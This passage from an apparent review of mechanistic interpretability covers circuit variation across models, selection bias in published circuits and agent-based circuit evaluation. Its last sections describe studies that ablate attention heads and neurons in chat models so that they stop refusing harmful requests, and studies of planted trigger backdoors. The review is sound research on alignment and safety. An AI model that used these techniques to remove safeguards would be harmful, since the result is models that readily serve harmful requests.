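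The circuits also differed between model sizes. Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M used no duplicate token heads for the task. Circuits in larger models generally had more components, with several heads sharing a job that fewer heads do in a small model. A list of roles from the small model would be a useful guide to the larger ones, but it would leave out duplicate token heads, and researchers would have to find the heads again in each model.

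All these models share their data and most of their design, so they are about as alike as models of different sizes can be. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this and think it very possible that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, would show less agreement.

### Different data and different architectures

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared models with less in common. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers from different developers, trained on different text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only 8 of the 64 alternative MLPs, or "experts", in a layer. It uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

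Xu looked for heads whose attention patterns matched those of four head classes in the IOI circuit, ablated each group, and recorded how often the model's top prediction was still the right name. The table gives the change in this rate in percentage points.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
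| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important group of heads differs between models: previous token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that researchers should identify the circuit separately in every model. For the S-inhibition and name mover groups, Xu also ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers as a comparison. Ablating random heads lowered OLMoE's score by only 0.5 points on average, against 18 for its name movers, so the larger drop isn't just a general effect of removing heads.

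But the three models may have more in common than the headline result suggests. By logit difference, the measure most IOI studies use, the S-inhibition group matters a great deal in OLMoE too. Ablating it cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, though accuracy barely changed. Accuracy here requires the right name to beat every other word, including "the", so OLMoE scores only 58.6% even though it ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts.

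Pythia also seems to use the late heads. Ablating the name mover and S-inhibition groups together changed its logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, which means it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. That fits the route through late heads that Tigges and colleagues found in this family. Previous token heads act earlier, and removing an early head can do more harm than removing one of several later heads that depend on its output.

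The largest drop from ablation is an unreliable guide to the algorithm a model uses. Xu treats name movers as the leading class in GPT-2 small, but ablating them has little effect because other heads compensate. If GPT-2 small were judged by the largest drop, as the other models are, name movers might not lead there either.

The labels are also uncertain because Xu assigned them from attention patterns alone. Xu labels heads as S-inhibition heads if they attend from the end of the prompt to the repeated name, but describes the ones in OLMo as lowering that name's score directly. Copy suppression heads do this, whereas S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small steer the name movers. If these OLMo heads are copy suppression heads, OLMo may resemble Pythia more than the labels suggest. Testing what the heads write to the residual stream could settle this.

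Xu's better evidence for a real difference comes from the task of completing a range of years. Ablating the five heads that attend most selectively to the starting year lowered Pythia's performance by 69 points. Ablating heads chosen the same way lowered performance by about 1 point in OLMo and about 5 in OLMoE. Ablating random heads made almost no difference in any of the three models. Ablating the selected heads in OLMo did reduce its preference for valid years, but Pythia clearly depends on its selected heads far more.

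Xu also tested sequences such as days of the week, and questions about which person lives in which city. On the city questions, previous token heads were the leading type in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points. Xu therefore overstates the variety in reporting that no two of the twelve cases (four tasks in each of three models) share a leading head type with an effect of similar size.

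Xu's single-author preprint reports a baseline for GPT-2 small that is close to chance: the model prefers the right name on 57% of IOI prompts, where Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. Both figures measure how often the right name outscores the wrong one, so a difference in metric can't explain the gap. Xu's figure is probably mistaken, because several other groups have found a large positive logit difference in GPT-2 small. One possible cause is a mismatch with GPT-2's tokenizer, since Xu designed the prompts around the tokenizers of the three larger models. The larger models' own baselines look normal, but the probable error is a reason to want a replication.

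Xu also had only one trained copy of each model, so the differences could come from the data, the architecture or the random seed. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models in general build on previous token heads, but the evidence comes from only three tasks in one such model.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Studying small models can't reveal a circuit that only large ones have. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models on multiple-choice exam questions with options labelled A to D. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26%, about chance, but did somewhat better when scored on the text of the answers. The smaller model seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to match an answer to its letter.

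Lieberum and colleagues looked for the heads that supply this ability in the largest model, which has 5,120 heads in 80 layers. They limited the search to six topics the model knew well. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Transferring the activations of these 45 components from one question to another was enough to recover almost all of the model's performance.

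The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise its logit. They depend on earlier heads for information about which letter is right. One of those earlier heads, 24.18, carries information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

So the usual methods worked on a model hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 small, at least for the last steps of the circuit. As in small models, the measurements were sometimes hard to reconcile. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for the difference.

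They then tried to work out what the correct letter heads respond to. On ordinary exam questions, they could compress each head's queries, keys and values to three dimensions without losing performance. The compressed queries and keys seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "third option", while the values represented the letter itself.

If this description is right, heads that look for the third item should still find it when the options have random letters instead of A, B, C and D. The description only partly explained the heads' behaviour on such prompts. They also use something that did not show while the labels stayed the same. Lieberum and colleagues had found the heads and their function on exam questions, but not a rule that predicted the heads' behaviour under new labels.

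In 2026, Luger and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the multiple-choice head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Its role was clear on multiple-choice questions but much harder to state for ordinary text.

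## How the choice of tasks, prompts and heads biases the catalogue

Researchers have looked for the same few circuits on new prompts, in new tasks and in new models, with mixed results. Before each of these circuits was published, someone chose a behaviour, a model, a set of prompts, a measure of success and a rule for which heads count, and then decided that the result was worth publishing. Each choice makes some kinds of mechanism more likely than others to enter the catalogue. The result is selection bias, meaning that the mechanisms studied differ systematically from those researchers want to draw conclusions about.

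Selection bias can limit how far a published circuit generalizes without making the account of that circuit wrong. If researchers picked the name movers' task partly because they expected it to be easy, their account of the name movers could be right in every detail and still be a poor guide to how models refuse requests.

### Choosing what to explain

Wang and colleagues say they chose IOI because it "is linguistically meaningful and admits an interpretable algorithm". That was a sensible requirement for an early attempt, but it makes their success weaker evidence about behaviours for which nobody can write down such an algorithm.

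In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the workflow behind several circuit studies and recommend starting with a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one would involve "a mix of circuits" and be harder to interpret. They also consider it intractable to reverse-engineer everything a language model does, which leaves individual tasks as the only option.

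In their 2024 review, Rai and colleagues advise researchers to pick behaviours that the model performs with high accuracy, since a model that performs poorly may have no well-defined mechanism to find. This advice is reasonable, but it means the catalogue mostly describes how models succeed. Many safety questions are about inconsistent behaviour, such as a model that refuses a harmful request in nine wordings and complies with the tenth.

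The IOI prompt templates use only names, places and objects that GPT-2 small receives as single tokens. This lets a researcher judge the answer from one pair of logits, but it excludes names like "Dursley" that are split into several tokens. That could bias the catalogue, because Feucht and colleagues found that the heads that copy whole words are mostly different from those that copy single tokens.

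The usual metric, logit difference, also rules out many behaviours because it compares the right answer with a specific wrong one. "John" is the obvious wrong answer to use when the right one is "Mary", but a page of medical advice has no obvious equivalent.

The choice of metric also affects which circuit a search finds. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, a search method that works backwards from the output and deletes every connection whose removal changes the chosen metric by less than a set threshold. It recovered the known circuit for completing Python documentation well when it used that task's own metric. On IOI, it did worse with the logit difference than with a general measure of how far the model's predictions had moved. A researcher who tries several metrics and keeps the one that gives the cleanest circuit has made another selection, perhaps without noticing.

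### A tally of published circuits

The review by Rai and colleagues lists seven circuits. They say the list isn't complete, but it gives a fair idea of what a newcomer to the field would take to be the standard examples.

| Circuit | Model | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Two-layer toy model, GPT-2 small | Copy a token from the prompt |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Copy a name from the prompt |
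| Documentation | Four-layer toy model | Copy a parameter name from the prompt |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Pick a later year |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | Pick a pronoun for a profession |
| Subject-verb agreement | Pythia-70M | Pick a singular or plural verb |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3 8B | Calculate with two numbers |

Four of the seven circuits involve GPT-2 small, and only the arithmetic circuit comes from a larger model. Three of the tasks consist of copying something from the prompt, and all seven have an answer that a researcher can read off the next token.

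Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) later gathered a similar collection in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, made up of six published analyses that describe what each component does. Two are of IOI circuits and one is of the greater-than circuit. The others cover a circuit for acronyms in GPT-2 small, the Colored Objects circuit in GPT-2 medium, and an entity-tracking circuit that recalls what is in each box, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The two lists together cover ten different tasks. Researchers studied six of these in GPT-2 models, and at least five of the ten require the model to find something in the prompt and repeat it.

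Neither list has a circuit for refusing a request, telling the truth, flattering the user or carrying out a plan over several steps, or for any behaviour that takes a whole paragraph to appear. Of the behaviours listed, gender bias is the closest to a safety concern. In their review, Rai and colleagues mention research that had found internal features related to safety, some of which affect what the model writes, but they note that nobody had identified the circuits that use them.

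Copying may also be over-represented among named heads in particular, because attention heads move information between positions. A task that mainly requires moving a word should therefore depend on a few of them. When the MLPs do most of the computation, as in arithmetic, the heads may explain only how the inputs reach the right position. The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B has just six heads for addition but includes all the MLPs.

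### Looking under the streetlight

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have deliberately selected tasks that are simple to define and study. They call this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. They think this selection gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find a circuit for an arbitrary task, and say that attempts to do that have gone less well.

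The attempt they cite is *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), which is a less arbitrary example than the criticism suggests. The Google DeepMind team wanted to know how models store and recall facts, and chose a narrow task that would let them study this: recalling which sport an athlete plays. Miller and colleagues later re-tested the Pythia circuit for the same task. The DeepMind team made some progress on the overall circuit but mostly failed at its more ambitious goal of working out how the MLP layers turn an athlete's name into a sport.

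Experienced researchers chose a convenient task with a one-word answer and still got stuck when the main computation happened outside the attention heads. This arguably supports the streetlight criticism better than a failure on a vague task would, since that failure could be due to a poor definition of the task.

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) gives one reason why factual recall might be hard to describe simply. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", it uses several separate mechanisms of different kinds. Each adds to the score of the right answer, and the prediction comes from their sum.

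A behaviour is harder to find by ablation when it is spread across many heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 heads contribute equally to an answer. Removing any one of them lowers the logit difference by less than 2%, the cut-off Wang and colleagues used for backup name movers. A search with that cut-off would find none of the heads, although together they produce the whole answer. If three heads did the same work, each would account for a third of the logit difference, and the search would find all three.

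### How many behaviours are compact?

This difference in difficulty can badly distort our idea of what is typical. In this example, a behaviour is *compact* if a small circuit accounts for most of it and *diffuse* if it is spread across many components. The figures are invented.

Suppose a model has 1,000 behaviours, 20% of them compact and the rest diffuse. Researchers search for a circuit for every behaviour and find a publishable one for 80% of the compact behaviours and 10% of the diffuse ones.

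| | Compact | Diffuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Published circuits | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| No circuit found | 40 | 720 | 760 |

The share of published circuits that belong to compact behaviours is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.16}{0.24} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Somebody who read all the papers would conclude that two thirds of the model's behaviours are compact, when the real figure is one fifth, even if there were no bias in which behaviours people study. If researchers could partly tell which behaviours were promising, and so attempted half of the compact ones and a tenth of the diffuse ones, they would publish 80 circuits for compact behaviours and 8 for diffuse ones. Then 91% of the published circuits would be for compact behaviours.

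For a behaviour that isn't in the literature, the table gives a 20% chance that its circuit is compact if nobody has searched for it, and about 5% (40 in 760) if someone has searched and found nothing. Both figures are far below the two thirds that the published record suggests. A reader usually can't tell which of the two applies, because failed searches rarely appear in print.

Nobody knows the real rates, so we can't use the example to estimate how biased the actual catalogue is. But whatever the rates are, as long as searches succeed more often on compact behaviours, the published circuits will make behaviours look more compact than they are.

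The 80 published circuits for diffuse behaviours are a separate problem. Each would be a small circuit that satisfied its discoverers, although the model mostly produces the behaviour in other ways. The faithfulness score should expose some of these circuits, but Miller and colleagues showed that it depends heavily on the details of the test.

### The highest score among 144 heads

Selection also happens within a single study. Researchers score every head and then focus on the highest-scoring ones, whose scores tend to be overestimates.

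Suppose that none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small affects a behaviour, and that each head's measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise. Any one head's score will be close to zero on average, but the highest of the 144 scores will average about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above zero.

If a researcher had picked a head in advance, it would have had less than a 0.5% chance of scoring 2.6 or more. Reported alone, that would look like a discovery. With 144 heads to choose from, the chance that at least one of them scores that high is

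$$1 - (1 - 0.0047)^{144} \approx 0.49,$$

so it would happen in about half of all such studies. A search over connections has many more opportunities to go wrong. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and the highest of 32,000 pure-noise scores would average about 4.1.

Selecting the top-scoring heads also exaggerates the effects of heads that do matter. A head ranks near the top partly because of its true effect and partly because the researcher's prompts happened to raise its score. If the true effects varied as much as the noise, and both were normally distributed around zero, a head's true effect would on average be half its measured score.

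Noise can't explain away the name movers. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, which makes the noise about 14 times smaller than on a single pair, and other groups have since measured the same heads with their own prompts. Noise is a more serious worry for heads near a cut-off, such as the eight backup name movers, a list that Gong and colleagues later improved on. Averaging over many prompts also helps less if a head's effect varies mainly from one sentence template to another. In that case, 200 sentences from 15 templates are closer to 15 separate observations than to 200.

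### Deciding what to write up

According to Conmy and colleagues, researchers usually repeat the whole search with slightly different prompts, or a different way of dividing up the model, until they are satisfied with the explanation. They assign roles to the heads through a similar cycle of guessing and testing. Sharkey and colleagues point out that papers usually leave out this cycle and present only the final description.

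A reader who sees one clean attention pattern cannot tell how many roles the researcher tried to assign to the head before one fitted. With enough attempts, some description will fit a limited set of prompts by luck, so a role that fitted on the first attempt is better supported than one that fitted only after eight others had failed.

*Interpretability in the Wild* reports its own shortcomings better than most papers do. Wang and colleagues published the removals for which their circuit failed and the checks they had skipped, and much of the later criticism of the circuit starts from those admissions. Leaving them out would have made the paper harder to criticise and might well have made it look stronger.

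In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator that reruns a project's code, checks whether the results support the claims, and tests the findings on new data or another model. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had some coherence problem, such as conclusions based on insufficient results.

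Some of the failures were selections that the reports didn't disclose. One project's report omitted its criteria for choosing data, which the evaluator discovered only when trying to reproduce the work. A report on the acronym task gave a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit and the model, while a rerun gave 0.72 because the original had used only a subset of the examples. The error happened to make the circuit look worse, but readers couldn't have known from the report that any examples had been left out.

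These rates shouldn't be applied to published circuits in general. AI research agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, and only ten were human-written code repositories. Bai and colleagues also ran the evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it. Many failures were mundane problems, such as missing software packages, that make a result harder to verify but don't mean it's wrong.

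### Which remedy fixes which problem

Standard remedies exist for all of these biases, but they aren't interchangeable.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Scores that were high by luck on the first prompts | Quirks that all the prompts share, such as their templates |
| Matched random heads | Mistaking general damage from ablation for a specific role | Luck in choosing the top heads, if the prompts are the same |
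| Tasks fixed in advance | Choosing behaviours because they look easy | Noise and overfitting within each task |
| Published failures | Ignorance of how often searches succeed | Errors in the circuits that do get published |

Held-out prompts solve the problem in the example of the 144 heads. If the researcher measures the winning head again on fresh prompts, its score averages zero instead of 2.6, while a head with a real effect keeps that effect. But putting fresh names in the old templates tests little else. Nainani and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name, which exposed a problem that ordinary IOI prompts could not have shown, however many were used.

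The comparison with random heads from the same layers is easy to misuse. In the pure-noise example, the top head scores 2.6 standard deviations above the average random head on the prompts used to choose it, although neither head does anything. The control is informative only if the researcher uses new prompts, or applies the same selection procedure to the random heads and compares the top head with the top random head.

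Neither remedy changes how tasks are chosen. To reduce bias there, a research group could draw 20 behaviours at random from a record of what people ask a model to do, publish the list, and report what happened with every one. Some would have no clear metric, which would be useful to report. This would be expensive and the results would probably be discouraging, which may be why the catalogue isn't built this way.

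Published failures would fill in the bottom row of the table of invented behaviours. Without them, nobody can estimate the success rate of circuit searches from the literature, however carefully each successful study was done. Even a short note saying that a team spent three months on a task and found no small circuit would help. *Fact Finding* is valuable partly because it reports falling short of its main goal.

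### Known circuits as an answer key

A small catalogue becomes more influential when researchers use it to judge new methods. To test whether ACDC found the right connections (edges), Conmy and colleagues treated circuits from earlier work as "canonical". They counted each edge ACDC selected as correct if it was in the published circuit and as a false positive if it wasn't. On the greater-than task, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

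That result is impressive, and careful manual work is a reasonable benchmark, but the score treats the manual circuit as correct. A method loses marks for finding an important connection that the published IOI circuit lacks, or for leaving out an unnecessary one that it includes. Both problems are likely, because the circuit is known to fail tests of completeness and Shi and colleagues could delete a fifth of its edges with little effect. Conmy and colleagues recognised that such scores were imperfect and also used measures that don't rely on earlier circuits.

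Researchers will prefer methods that recover the known circuits for IOI and the greater-than task, and will use those methods to search for new circuits. Methods chosen this way are probably best at finding circuits that resemble the known ones.

By 2026 researchers were testing AI agents in the same way. Haklay and colleagues gave the components of the six published circuits to an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent could look at attention patterns, patch activations, see which tokens a component promotes and write its own prompts. It used the tools about 14 times for each component. A second language model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than Claude did when given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request.

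When asked what it knew about the IOI circuit, without being given any experimental results, Claude recited the heads by number. Its name movers, S-inhibition heads, previous token heads and induction heads all matched the original list. It also named the three duplicate token heads, but added two others, one of which is a previous token head. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering the circuit too.

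This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task while it was analysing the heads, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms. One of the exceptions, from the simpler system without an agent, described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. For entity tracking, Claude couldn't recite the paper, but it guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Haklay and colleagues think the small number of well-studied tasks makes such guesses easier.

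To see how much Claude relied on memory, researchers mixed random noise into the experimental results for IOI. If Claude were only repeating what it had read, the noise shouldn't affect its accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory can't be the whole explanation. With less noise, accuracy changed little, which could mean either that Claude was falling back on memory or that the patterns were still visible. The test also can't separate reasoning from recognition, because having read about name movers makes it easier to spot one in real data.

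The published labels weren't always right either. One paper calls head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. An agent scored against the published label would have lost marks for pointing out this problem.

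One proposed check doesn't require knowing the correct classes in advance. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The check swaps the QK and OV matrices of each pair of heads, then measures whether heads are more interchangeable within a named class than between classes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published classes scored between 0.02 and 0.21 across the five circuits tested, compared with −0.18 to −0.28 for random groupings.

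So the published names reflect something about how the heads function, though the classes aren't sharply separated. IOI had the highest score and Colored Objects the lowest. The test doesn't depend on published labels, but it starts from heads that researchers had already selected for a circuit, so it can't find any they missed.

### Narrow tasks as model organisms

The usual reply to the streetlight criticism is that other sciences also start with convenient cases. Biologists learned a great deal about heredity from fruit flies, which breed quickly and cost little to keep. Sharkey and colleagues, who make the criticism, also argue for using model organisms in interpretability. When many groups study the same system, they can share tools and check each other's results, so mistaken explanations are less likely to persist.

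Other researchers reinterpreted the IOI circuit's negative name movers, traced why the circuit can outscore the full model, and improved the list of backup heads. They could do this because everyone was studying the same 144 heads. If each group had picked a different behaviour in a different model, most of the errors they corrected would probably still be in the literature.

The defence therefore works well when the aim is to test methods. If a technique for finding circuits fails on GPT-2 small, there is little reason to trust it on a larger model. The defence also works for claims that something is *possible*, because one good example is enough to show that a language model can contain an attention head with a describable role, or that ablating a head can leave the behaviour intact because other heads take over.

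Studying one example closely doesn't show that it is typical. Biologists have to check whether a finding in flies holds for humans, though they have reason to expect some findings to carry over because flies and humans share ancestors and many genes. Language models share a basic architecture and much of their training text, so we can also expect some similarity between them. But comparisons between models suggest that types of head recur more reliably than particular heads or connections. These comparisons also provide little evidence about behaviours unlike those in the catalogue, because researchers mostly compared models on tasks already in it.

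GPT-2 small isn't an ideal model organism by the criteria of Sharkey and colleagues, who list GPT-2 among the models that meet only some of them. They want a model that is open, cheap to study and representative of many systems, with a repeatable training process, public training data and several copies trained from different seeds. The Pythia models have public data and copies from several seeds, so they would be better for finding out which parts of a circuit are accidents of one training run.

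Sharkey and colleagues also worry that a field that spends too long on its model organisms may produce true but practically useless statements about small networks, and may reward methods that fail in realistic settings. They recommend pursuing practical goals at the same time. Their two examples of work that could narrow the field in this way are a study of a toy model trained on modular addition and a 2024 study of refusal in larger models, so an important topic isn't enough by itself.

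## Experiments on heads tied to refusal and truthfulness

None of the standard circuits is for refusing harmful requests, but since 2024 several groups have searched for attention heads that refusals depend on. They could not reuse the IOI methods unchanged, because a refusal has no single right token. A chat model can refuse with "I cannot", "Sorry" or "As an AI", or it can start to answer and then stop. So researchers have to let the model write a whole response and then judge whether it is harmful.

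Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* that doing this for all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat would take about 850 hours on one GPU. They devised a faster score that takes about six hours.

### Scoring heads for refusal

The score compares the model's predictions for a harmful request $q$ before and after ablating head $h$:

$$\text{score}(h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q)\;\|\;p_{\setminus h}(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

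Here $p$ is the model's normal next-token probabilities, $p_{\setminus h}$ is the probabilities with the head ablated, and the KL divergence measures how much the two differ. Safety-trained models refuse in very similar words, so Zhou and colleagues assume that when ablating a head changes the prediction, the shift is probably towards compliance.

The score can't confirm that assumption because it measures only the size of the change in the model's output. In an invented example, a model starts its response with "I" 90% of the time, and with "Sure" and a stray comma 5% of the time each. Ablating one head lowers "I" to 45% and raises "Sure" to 50%. Ablating another lowers "I" to 45% and raises the comma to 50%. Both heads score 0.51, although the comma is a sign of incoherence rather than compliance.

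Zhou and colleagues tested the top heads by having Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5 write responses to harmful requests from the public datasets AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. Ablating a single head, chosen separately for each request, raised the share of responses counted as harmful from 4% to 64% in Llama-2 and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna. Because they chose and tested each head on the same request, these figures don't show that any one head matters for refusal in general.

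A second score, which measures how much ablating a head changes the main patterns in the model's final-layer activations across a whole collection of harmful requests, is better suited to that question. In Llama-2, ablating the top head on this ranking raised the harmful share on MaliciousInstruct by 63 percentage points, and ablating three heads raised it by 72. Ablating larger groups had less effect because the model began to write nonsense. In Vicuna, ablating the top head raised the harmful share by only 13 points.

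Zhou and colleagues also ablated each of Llama-2's heads individually on two of the collections. Ablating most heads made almost no difference, and the few that mattered were the same on both collections. This test covers every control head instead of a random few, so it is good evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few heads in this model. Ablating the safety heads also lowered Llama-2's scores on five ordinary benchmarks only slightly, which counts against general damage as the explanation.

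### What the ablation replaces

All of these figures come from one kind of ablation, which makes a head spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. The head still writes to the residual stream, but its output averages information from all those tokens. When Zhou and colleagues instead shrank heads' outputs almost to zero, using the ranking for whole collections, the harmful share in Llama-2 rose by an average of 2 points on MaliciousInstruct and didn't change on JailbreakBench. The two kinds of ablation also gave top-ten lists with hardly any heads in common.

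Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads matter because they extract important information from the request. That is plausible, but a head with flattened attention may also send later layers a misleading signal, which could itself do the damage, as with the zebra finches.

They also gave the Llama-2 chat model the attention weights of its base model, which hadn't had safety training. The combined model still refused nearly as reliably as the original chat model. Much of the effect of safety training therefore seems to come from changes outside the heads. Perhaps the heads pick out features of a request that the base model could already recognise, and the MLPs learned to turn those features into a refusal. In that case, "safety head" describes how the chat model uses the head, and the head itself may do something more general.

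This would also explain why Llama-2 and Vicuna share many of their top heads. Both come from the same base model, so the overlap is weak evidence that other model families have similar heads.

### Deciding what counts as harmful

Zhou and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of about 40 words or phrases. The list includes "I cannot" and "unethical", but also "However", "In fact" and "responsible". Under this rule, a harmful answer containing the word "However" counts as safe, and an evasive answer with none of the listed phrases counts as harmful. They also counted very short or repetitive responses as harmless. These errors could make the 64% too high or too low, and it's hard to say by how much.

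Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ablated up to 200 heads in each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They judged the responses with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the share of responses that began "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by" rose from 4% with 100 heads ablated to 46% with 200. A keyword judge would count all of these as refusals, but Huang and colleagues think the model was confused.

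*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) counts an ablation as evidence for a refusal circuit only if the model goes from refusing to giving coherent harmful answers, without comparable damage to its responses to harmless requests. Broad ablations failed this test because the model wrote the same garbage for harmful and harmless requests.

### Disagreement about which heads matter

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Huang and colleagues ranked heads by how much each one wrote along the *refusal direction*, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They measured this at the last token of each of 50 AdvBench prompts. In Llama-2, the same heads repeatedly ranked near the top. These heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found that model's important heads mainly in early layers.

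Both lists could be right. In the IOI circuit, a method that measures only what heads write along the answer's direction would find the name movers but miss the earlier duplicate token heads. Similarly, an early head might detect something harmful in a request and pass this on to later heads that write along the refusal direction. Path patching between the two groups of heads could test this.

Huang and colleagues' ranking also has a weakness, because it uses the size of a head's contribution and ignores the sign. A head that contributes strongly against refusal ranks as high as one that contributes equally strongly towards it.

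The studies also differ in how many heads they count, so "a small subset" of heads can mean quite different things when they say that safety depends on one. Zhou and colleagues focus on one to five heads. *First Token Matters* (2026) ranks heads by attribution scores for their connections and selects 200 in each of two models, which is about a fifth of all the heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### SafeSeek and the role of neurons

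Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, searched for heads and MLP neurons together. Their method learns an on-off switch for every component and looks for a small set whose removal stops the model from refusing while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. They used 100 examples from one dataset for the search, then tested the result on similar examples and on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

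| Components removed | Harmful responses, similar prompts | Harmful responses, AgentHarm | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% | 0 |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | −5.5 |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | −10.4 |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | −5.5 |

The search is designed to produce a loss of refusal, so a large effect on similar prompts is unsurprising. The AgentHarm results are more informative because they show that the components matter beyond the dataset used to find them.

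The results also suggest that heads aren't the best place to look for refusal in this model. Removing only heads affected refusal less than removing only neurons, and damaged general knowledge more. This fits the finding that a chat model can keep refusing with its base model's attention weights, but is harder to reconcile with the idea that a few heads are the refusal mechanism.

Yu and colleagues also looked for a small circuit that could produce refusals by itself. With only about 0.3% of the heads and 1.4% of the neurons running, the Llama model gave no harmful responses on either test, and they conclude that the circuit is sufficient for refusal. But a model with almost everything switched off may write nonsense, which would also be harmless. In another of their experiments, they attribute a 0% rate to the model's collapse.

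The set of components removed can't be the same as the set that ran alone, because the first has about 31 heads and the second has about three. These results therefore show, at most, that one set is necessary and a different one is sufficient.

### Fixed triggers and varied requests

Yu and colleagues also studied backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model by training it to respond to a trigger. They are a useful comparison because they can be as uniform as IOI prompts. One backdoor made the model give a set refusal whenever a particular phrase appeared. Removing 0.42% of Llama's neurons reduced the response rate on a new dataset from 100% to 0.4%, while the MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points.

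In Llama, the backdoor was harder to remove when its trigger could be worded in many ways. When any text in a poetic style made the model misclassify news articles, removing the circuit still left the backdoor working on 30.1% of triggered inputs from a new dataset. We would expect this if uniform behaviours are easier to isolate, but Qwen3-8B showed hardly any difference. Its backdoor still worked on 5.5% of triggered inputs with the fixed phrase and 6.6% with the poetic style.

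Harmful requests vary far more than either trigger. Their topics range from fraud to malware, and people can phrase them as questions, stories or lists of smaller tasks. A head that matters for the direct requests in AdvBench may not matter for other harmful requests. Testing the head on JailbreakBench as well is useful, but both collections contain mostly short, direct requests. AgentHarm is a harder test because its tasks are less like the requests used to find the head.

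The safety head can also affect later parts of a response, which a score based on the next token alone could miss. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-2 on AdvBench requests after it had already begun to comply. The model sometimes corrected itself partway through, and 35% of its responses ended up harmful. When they flattened the safety head's attention, 68% did.

### Why silencing safety heads may change nothing

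In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) found that silencing up to 20 of the heads they ranked most important for safety reversed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals in each of three models. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* also reports no compact refusal circuit among the attention heads of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, although it didn't test the MLPs. These results seem hard to reconcile with the large effect of a single head in Llama-2.

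The two papers' results may differ partly because they ranked heads differently. Srivastava and Panda ranked heads by how much attention they pay to the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. A head can attend to the system prompt without affecting refusal, and because that prompt comes first, the ranking may have picked some attention sinks. Zhou and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of ablating them, which makes large effects in a later ablation test much more likely.

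The two studies also used different kinds of ablation. Srivastava and Panda removed the heads' output. When Zhou and colleagues did something similar, they found almost no effect on whole collections, so the studies may not conflict on this point.

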